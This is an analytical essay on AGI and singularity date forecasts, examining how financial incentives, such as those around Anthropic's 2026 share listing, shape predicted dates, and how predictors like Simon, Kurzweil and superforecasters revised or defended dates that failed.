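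The meeting of AI safety leaders shows how hard it is to detect this. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by central community members to read, and then reported their answers as agreement among leaders. The complaint was mainly about which risks deserved more attention, but the same survey also asked for AGI dates. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but the organiser did not have the full data to check.

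Groups that look separate can also share members. 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, as one of its five groups of experts. Lifland was one of the team's leaders and also worked on *AI 2027*, so Samotsvety and *AI 2027* are not fully independent sources.

Some forecasters try to prevent such copying by publishing what they would think if they ignored everyone else. One forecaster in *Broad Timelines*, a forum post with its discussion, does this to avoid "deference cascades". The published median is slightly earlier than the one this forecaster believes after taking other people's views into account.

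## Who gains from an early or a late date

People who doubt a predicted date often point to what the predictor would gain from it. They may mean only that the predictor has an incentive to name such a date, which is usually easy to establish from public records. They may also mean that the incentive changed the date, which is harder to show because nobody knows what the predictor would have said without it. Even a date changed by an incentive can turn out to be right, so neither claim shows that the date is wrong, though many doubters conclude that it is.

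The most useful date depends on what the predictor wants. Investors usually hope for a return within about a decade, and legislators seldom act on a danger they could leave to their successors. A predictor who wants funding or a new law gains most from a date close enough to persuade them to act, but far enough away that the money arrives or the law passes before anyone can check the prediction.

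### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists have studied how such promises work in other technologies. Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) argues that many ventures in science and technology get their momentum from expectations about the future. These expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when its backers must keep funding it though nobody has shown that it is useful. In *About the network*, the Expectations Network, a group of researchers who have studied the subject since 2002, gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of fields that relied heavily on visionary claims. Such early claims often far exceed the results.

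A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a technology would take twenty years at current spending, and someone announces that it will arrive in ten. The forecast is wrong if spending stays the same, but if it persuades investors to double their spending and the work then goes twice as fast, the technology arrives on time. Chip makers did something similar when they treated Moore's law as a target. Singularity dates may have had the same effect by drawing people and money into AI, although nobody seems to have measured it.

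A prediction can also make itself less likely to come true. Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment, and a field that loses its backers after a disappointment will progress more slowly than it would have with steady support. A warning may even prevent what it predicts, which is usually its purpose. A campaigner who says that people will lose control of AI in 2028 hopes that governments will act in time to prevent it. Whether a date came true is therefore poor evidence of whether someone chose it to raise money.

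### Singularity organisations

The Singularity Institute depended on donors such as Thiel, so it had a clear reason to say that AI was near. But its staff's forecasts moved the other way, from Yudkowsky's 2021 to the very wide range that Muehlhauser published in 2013. The institute didn't need an early date to raise money, because a donor who thinks AI could destroy humanity may want to fund research even if AI has only a small chance of arriving within thirty years. Also, no single year can prove such a wide forecast wrong.

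Singularity University had a more commercial interest in an early date, because customers have more reason to pay for training about new technology if they expect it soon. But Kurzweil, its co-founder, had published both of his dates by 2005, and the organisation opened in 2008. Its income can't explain why he chose those dates, though it may have given him a reason to keep them. The same is true of his role as an adviser to Subsense, a company working on links between brains and computers, which Fortune mentioned in November 2026. The company would benefit if people believed his forecast that humans will merge with machines, but he had made that forecast two decades earlier.

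Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose company Novamente was trying to develop AGI, openly linked money and dates. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that he now had seven years to go, which still pointed to 2016. He had said, though, that it would take ten years only if people really tried.

He described what trying would involve in a blog post, *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010). AGI enthusiasts often asked him whether he needed something like the Manhattan Project. He answered by describing the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and wrote that far more funding could probably speed up the work further. At the time, Novamente could fund only a little work on OpenCog, his AGI project, and did so by combining it with other projects.

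Potential backers could see from Goertzel's date what they would get for their money. This is a sensible way to talk about research, which needs funding before it can begin. But nobody could check the date unless someone paid for the work, and Goertzel could decide how much effort counted as trying. According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel later held that people could have had AGI by now if they had tried. AI companies have since spent enormous sums, but mostly on methods unlike his, so their results don't test his claim. A cautious donor in 2010 could have asked which abilities his system would have after each year of full funding.

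### What Anthropic's investors had to believe

AI companies have far more money at stake. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the largest share offering in history. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the company has to reserve much of its computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use.

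These figures show how much growth the company needed investors to expect. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* gives the forecast for 2028 and reports that the owners' hopes of a valuation above $2 trillion depended on it.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
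| Revenue, year to September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Revenue forecast for 2028 | $190 billion to $200 billion |
| Possible spending under computing agreements | up to $807 billion |

Revenue would have to rise more than fivefold in just over two years, which is easier to believe if much more powerful AI is close. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* quotes Anthropic's claim to investors that "Powerful AI" "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the core of the business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

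On 2 November, less than three weeks before the listing, Anthropic updated the prospectus to say that, based on its expectations of future models, it might imminently reach its own threshold for drastically faster progress due to AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. METR estimated that month that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both figures can be correct, but the code figure makes the change look much larger. A company that gains from early dates can encourage them without saying anything false, by choosing which measurements to publish.

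A claim in a prospectus deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast, because a company that misleads investors can face legal action. But the law also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Anthropic's warning that progress might soon speed up sharply protects the company if that happens, and the company loses little if it doesn't.

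Anthropic has a strong reason to get its private forecast right, because the bills from its computing contracts could ruin the company if powerful AI arrived several years later than its managers expected. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the $807 billion estimate mixes fixed commitments with spending that may never happen. Reuters had earlier counted at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of that, roughly $414 billion, even if it didn't use the computing power. That is almost twelve times its revenue in the year to September.

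Outsiders can compare what executives predict with what they buy. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power, given that Amodei, its chief executive, expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Buying too little could mean that Amodei was less sure of the date than he sounded. It could equally be prudence, since a company can be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if the revenue comes a year late. A company that has signed contracts running to 2045 has even more reason to keep investors optimistic.

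Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile, shows how hard it is to separate belief from salesmanship. Amodei called himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast" and said he was speaking more forcefully because powerful AI was getting closer. His company, Anthropic, was then worth $61 billion and earned most of its revenue from companies that built its models into their own products, so it stood to gain directly from faster progress. He had also predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Such a forecast angers some people, but employers can also read it as an estimate of how much work they might give to Anthropic's models.

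Marcus dismisses executives' statements about the singularity, writing that "outlandish claims" are practically part of the job. That may explain why executives make such statements, but Todd found that they have recently predicted progress more accurately than people with much less to gain.

### Safety charities and campaigners

Charities that work on AI safety can appeal for money more urgently if the danger is near. But the very earliest dates wouldn't suit them, because a donor who expects superintelligence in six months may see little point in paying for a three-year research project. Campaigners for new laws also benefit from a date within the next few years. When Amodei asked Congress to make AI companies wait before using a new model to build the next, he argued that AI might soon be able to build its own successor. If that were thirty years away, Congress could leave the matter to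 a later Congress.

Some critics suspect that the organisations supplying evidence for forecasts are too close to the AI companies. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in a September 2026 post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He gave no details in the post. The charge matters because many forecasts start from METR's numbers. Other researchers can check METR's time horizons by running their own tests on public models, but outsiders can't check its estimate of progress inside Anthropic, so the charge is more troubling for that estimate.

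*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Such independence is hard to achieve. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, with people directing, checking and revising it.

### Who gains from a late date

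A company that wants to avoid regulation gains if legislators think powerful AI is far away. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation benefits from spreading doubt about the evidence, because doubt delays action. It criticises a 2024 article on AI policy for leaving out the business ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. It also reports that most academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

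These ties show an incentive to give a later date, but not that anyone acted on it. The same company may even want its investors to expect powerful AI soon and its regulators to expect it much later. Huang's two statements in 2026 fit this pattern. Telling people that AGI had effectively arrived gives them a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, and dismissing the singularity as "made up" makes strict rules seem unnecessary. He may well believe both statements, since they don't contradict each other.

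Governments that prefer not to regulate have a similar interest. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, describes Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, as seeing gradual improvement in a competitive market rather than mass unemployment or catastrophe. If that was right, the government had no urgent reason to intervene.

Critics of AI usually have less money at stake, but they can lose their reputations if AI arrives early. Marcus has written that superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, and his bet with Brundage gives him another reason to hope for slow progress. The bet also makes his forecast easier to check than the claims of a critic who says only that executives exaggerate. Academics who specialise in other approaches to AI may prefer to believe that language models will reach a limit and that the field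 will need their ideas.

People can also expect AI too late without gaining anything from it, as the public and superforecasters recently did.

### What the calls to slow down cost

If people in AI companies predict powerful AI soon only to raise their companies' value, we would expect them to avoid anything that lowers it. Several people did such things in 2026, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by such warnings but that some of it could be public relations before the companies' share offerings. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his job. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the danger was near, though he could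 still be wrong.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put any of them behind its rivals. Still, many signers probably owned shares in companies that were growing very fast, and they were asking for ways to slow the development of what those companies sell.

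On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and AI companies' shares fell sharply, according to Dagens PS. If he was trying to raise Anthropic's value before its listing, the early market reaction didn't help. But none of the companies supporting a slowdown had named a model it would delay, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out. Ten days after Amodei's call, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It said its call for a slower pace applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue depended on new models, and that safety work had used only about 6% of the company's research computing power in a sample week in July.

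Sacks responded to the September call by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead". He argued that they dominated the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. They already had a commercial reason to do so, he said, because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In his view, slowing down voluntarily would earn them goodwill, while failing to do so would show that the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by large companies to obtain rules that protect them from smaller competitors.

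At the end of September, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security and safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued.

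Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the best sceptical account of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could confirm the new one, and the company would decide for itself when it was ready. Its money-making products had come out on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the news, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

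Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October. Tech Trenches says the company presented the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But the timing is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay to sell shares. It told buyers before the listing, in a section on business risks, that its progress would be slower, and drew attention to the delay only after it had their money. The delay probably happened and probably hurt the business somewhat, but six weeks is too short to show how much the company would sacrifice for its beliefs. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that the company has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

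By Sacks's own test, the delay should have earned some goodwill, but he again accused Amodei of regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his objection that the proposed rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers could not. The objection is fair for compulsory audits if they apply to small companies, but much weaker for the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next, because that would slow the leaders most and give others time to catch up. Sacks had also accused the companies of wanting government approval to replace product liability. Amodei rejected that in his November essay, arguing that companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm.

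Sincere people can also propose rules that suit them. Albergotti judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that the company's employees were genuinely worried but thought them hypocritical for continuing to build AI. The events of 2026 support Albergotti's judgement that the leaders are sincere, at least about the danger. They are much weaker evidence that the leaders believe the date, because someone who gives AI a 10% chance of escaping control within three years might make the same sacrifices as someone who thinks it almost certain.

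### How to test whether incentives move dates

No study appears to have compared AI forecasts by how much money the forecasters had at stake, but there is evidence that a different incentive makes forecasters give earlier dates. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, examined events that could happen at any time, such as volcanic eruptions and technological breakthroughs. Forecasters usually get credit for predicting such an event only once it has happened, which may be soon or decades away. People who prefer quick rewards therefore gain by overstating the chance that the event will come early.

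Hoga and Lehmann worked out the best forecast, under a standard scoring rule, for someone who values later rewards less. The forecaster takes their honest probability for each date, reduces it by the discount they apply to a reward at that date, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose someone believes the singularity has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, so the date by which they give it an even chance is always twenty years away. If they value a reward about 5% less for each year they have to wait, their best forecast puts the even-chance date about eight years away. With a discount of 1%, it is between fifteen and sixteen years away.

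They then analysed data from Metaculus and found strong evidence that forecasters adjust their predictions in this way. A forecasting website therefore isn't a neutral standard for judging whether company heads give early dates, because its users can also have a reason to give early dates. They also describe a related problem in which forecasts get attention mainly after extreme events, which makes people who always predict disaster look more skilful than they are.

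The LEAP panel comes closest to comparing forecasts by financial stake. Staff at AI companies answered much like the other experts, so working for one doesn't seem to shift a person's forecasts much. The companies' heads gave much earlier dates, but they also have larger financial stakes than their staff, speak in public to investors, and may know more about unreleased models. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

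To test properly whether financial interests affect people's dates, researchers would need to ask people at AI companies, universities, charities and government agencies to date the same precisely defined event. They would record each person's shares, salary, donations and research funding, and how much of the shares each had promised to give away, since some Anthropic employees have pledged theirs to charity. They could then ask a randomly chosen half to answer anonymously and the rest to answer under their own names. If people give earlier dates in public to attract money, the gap between named and anonymous answers should be largest among those with the most to gain. Asking the same people again after they changed jobs or sold their shares would help separate the effect of money from the beliefs that led them to take the job.

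If individual dates typically differ from the average by about 15 years, the study would need roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-year difference between their average dates. LEAP's whole panel of experts is less than half the size of the two groups combined. For a ten-year difference, about 35 people in each group would be enough.

To learn whether a financial stake makes dates less accurate, the researchers would also need to ask questions that can be answered within a year or two, such as how well AI will do on a particular test. People with more at stake might give earlier dates and still be more accurate, because they know more or because they would lose more by being wrong. RAND's report treats investment in AI as useful evidence because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong, calling it "informed bets by actors with skin in the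 game".

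## What predictors do when a date fails or passes

Many predicted dates have already passed, so anyone can check them against events and see how the predictors reacted. A predictor whose date fails can admit the error, postpone the date, redefine the event, claim partial success, or revise the forecast by a rule announced beforehand. Sceptics have faced the same choice, because many forecasts of AI milestones turned out to be far too late.

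### Expired dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they still could not. Good predicted a computer that could design a better computer for 1978 and an ultraintelligent machine for 2000, and both predictions also failed.

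Good, who lived until 2009, is known to have revised his opinion of the machine's effects, but not of its date. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", and he still expected machines to take over.

Expertise did little to prevent such errors. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers, who included McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a record of solving hard problems with simple models. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts.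 Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, although it was wildly wrong.

Yudkowsky admitted his error. His best guess was once that the singularity would come between 2008 and 2015, and he widened this to 2005 to 2020 to cover the dates he thought likely. He also had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him $100 million a year. Nobody did, so the target was never tested, but the wider range has expired. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He clearly retracted his early work this way, but he didn't explain which steps in his reasoning were wrong. His rejection of hardware trends as a way of dating AI is more useful, because others can avoid that method too.

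A group's predicted dates can move later without any member changing their own. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones. The median milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the surveys. Only about 6% of the people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so few of them could have been revising their own predictions. Alexander suggests that people partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few for an easy task and fifty for a hard one, regardless of the current year.

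The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reinterpreted his own sceptical claim about AI. In "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for RAND, he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also wrote that digital computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that nobody could then work directly toward building intelligent ones. He later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the paper strongly suggests a limit, and that readers should judge a prediction by its original words.

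A forecast is harder to reinterpret when it comes with a schedule for grading it. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight that run to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) contains the first of his annual grades. The *AI 2027* forecasters revised their dates by a rule, measuring how fast AI had progressed compared with their scenario and stretching the remaining time to match.

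### Amodei's dates for powerful AI

Amodei's predicted dates are only now arriving. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he wrote in a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He presented this as a repetition of what he had written in 2024, without mentioning that the earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027.

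He defined the event more carefully than most predictors. Powerful AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and more skilled than the best people at anything a person can do through a computer. It must be able to work alone for days or weeks, and developers must be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

By December 2026 AI had met part of this definition, most clearly by proving previously unproved theorems. But AI agents still failed at many research tasks that take a person a few hours, and no publicly known system met the whole definition.

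The 2024 statement hasn't strictly failed, because it gave only the earliest date he thought possible. In the January essay, he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, but gave no percentages. Anthropic made a more definite forecast in March 2025, telling the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast will fail within months unless AI improves very quickly.

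Amodei also wrote that many of the social effects might follow a few years after the technology. This is reasonable, but it means slow economic change would not count against his dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. If powerful AI arrives late, he could give the slowdown as the reason, though the delay Anthropic has announced so far, of at least six weeks, would explain very little.

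### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. Luu points out in *futurist predictions* that other people, including Diamandis, often repeat this figure.

Armstrong and colleagues divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in random order and accepted anything that was true by 2011. They made 531 assessments, an average of 59 each. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports results from a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. That group graded more harshly, but its grading was less rigorous because nobody had randomised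 the order. In 2020, another 34 volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

| Who graded | Predictions for | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because they were only a few years late, but this explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. Without those 12, his score would still be 78%, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. Even if they had counted every undecided assessment in his favour, their total would have been only 54%.

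Much of the difference probably comes from how generously he read his own words. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to twelve, he counted the devices on a desk and pointed out that a chip with several cores contains several computers. For "Most portable computers do not have keyboards", he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He also defended his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, while citing a forecast that one main type would have 6% of the market by 2015.

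The volunteers could have been wrong too. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that they might not have known about the newest products, and that some predictions were too vague to grade consistently. Another noted that if three statements depend on a fourth, grading them separately counts one mistake as four. Researchers could measure some of these effects by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again.

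Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but others were easy. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, and as true the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Both counted equally. Without grades for other people's forecasts from 1999, nobody can tell how much better Kurzweil did than a well-informed person would have.

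Kurzweil's successes with gadgets are weak evidence for his singularity date of 2045. He began studying trends so that he could time his own inventions, and predicting which devices will be on sale in ten years is close to that work. He set the 2045 date forty years ahead, and the share of his predictions that were correct fell from 42% at ten years to 24% at twenty, although different people graded each set. Many of the successes also follow from a single trend, the falling price of computing, so they aren't dozens of independent confirmations. A commenter found his forecasts about software much better than those about hardware and biology. His singularity requires connecting brains to computers, which depends on all three.

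Kurzweil has also explained how he would claim partial success if he lost his bet with Kapor. In his film about the singularity, an AI character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil writes that Kapor would win the money, but that his own view of the future would be "essentially correct", since his critics expect a machine to take centuries to pass the test or never to pass it. This is a fair comparison, because four years is a small error in a thirty-year forecast. But he sets no limit on how late the machine could be before he would count himself wrong, so he could use the same argument to excuse almost any date.

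### Forecasts that were too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four things that AI went on to do by mid-2025:

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
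| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models improved several of the results at once, so they weren't independent, and the forecasters' error was less extreme than that. The forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology, since they expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

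The superforecasters' longer forecasts are harder to grade. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, and only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. By 2026 the LEAP superforecasters' date for AGI was 2047, though the definitions differ. Some of the 2022 answers also contradict one another. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. If everyone had answered consistently, the figure for 2100 would be at least as high as the one for 2070.

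Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In 2023, Alexander checked the 2016 answers and found that the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. The 2022 answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected, eight of them at times the researchers had given less than a 10% chance. At least three had already happened before the survey, including a program's 2019 win over champion poker players. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

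Sceptics have also expected some achievements to take much longer than they did. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov 18 years later. Hofstadter responded more openly than most, telling an interviewer in 2023 that progress in AI was undermining some of his deepest beliefs.

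Some errors on both sides have been measured in decades:

| Forecast | Year made | Date given | When it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, a computer chess champion | 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon, machines that can do any human work | 1965 | by 1985 | Not by December 2026 | At least 41 years too early |
| Good, an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | by 2000 | Not by December 2026 | At least 26 years too early |
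| AI researchers, theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years too late |
| AI researchers, theorems fit for top journals | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 | 11 years too late |

Simple counts can't show which side errs more often, because the result depends on when the count is made. A singularity date that is too late can't be proved wrong until the singularity happens, so every date that has expired so far was too early. The 2023 count of the 2022 survey could only find dates that were too late, because the earliest date in the survey was 2024. Even so, timing can't explain eight surprisingly early milestones in about a year. If the researchers had judged their uncertainty well, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come so early. But most of the eight came from one system, ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate surprises would be.

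### The comparison with religion

Critics often compare singularity dates with predictions of the end of the world. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued for this comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a perfect one to replace it soon. They also expect to live there in better bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means transferring human minds to machines.

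The comparison fits Kurzweil well, since he hopes to escape death and to bring back a version of his father. It fits Good and Vinge less well, because their arguments don't depend on anyone being saved. Amodei has complained that some people who are more worried about AI than he is think about the risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He considers prophecies of doom as unhelpful as prophecies of salvation. Zvi answers in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the label attacks people instead of their arguments.

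That is also the believers' best reply to Geraci. A resemblance between two hopes is not evidence about whether or when a machine will exist. Describing a vaccine in the language of salvation would not change how well it works. The resemblance is a reason to be careful with forecasts that rest on personal judgement, since people in a close community may encourage one another's hopes, but it has no bearing on a calculation that outsiders can check.

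Critics also draw on religion to predict how believers will behave when a date fails. Their usual source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They sent observers to join a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who said a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the members who had waited together believed more strongly and began looking for converts. The case became the classic example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events.

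Archival research has undermined this account. In "Debunking *When Prophecy Fails*" (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened papers to argue that the group had sought converts well before the date and largely fell apart afterwards. He also found that the researchers had influenced events and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Martin herself, however, went on reporting messages from other worlds for decades. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden had already found a different reaction in 1962, in a religious group that spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Its members kept their faith but did not try to convert others.

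The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that believers grow more convinced after a failure. A better-documented religious reaction is to keep the date and change the event. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and they helped to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Kurzweil's supporters could do something similar in 2045 by deciding that using a chatbot counts as merging with a machine.

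### Honest revision and evasion

A forecast can imply a later date once time passes without the event, so moving the date isn't evasive in itself. Suppose that in early 2026 someone gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of 2030, with the added probability spread evenly over those three years. Their even-chance date, when the probability reaches 50%, is early 2029. If 2027 ends without powerful AI, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 85% to 79% (55/70), and the even-chance date moves to late 2029. This delay of about ten months follows from the original numbers. If the forecaster instead moves the date by two years, they have changed their mind about something and should explain what.

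Honest revisions can move a date earlier or later. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus forecasters in 2020 expected AGI to be 50 years away, and that by February 2026 they expected it in 2033, although their forecast had moved two years later over the previous year.

Readers can more easily tell whether a predictor is revising a forecast or evading its failure when the predictor keeps the old forecast public, says what would have counted as failure, and lets someone else judge. Kurzweil kept his predictions for 2009 public, but he graded them himself. His bet with Kapor meets all three conditions. He can argue in 2030 that a machine came close, but he will still have to pay if none passed the Turing test.
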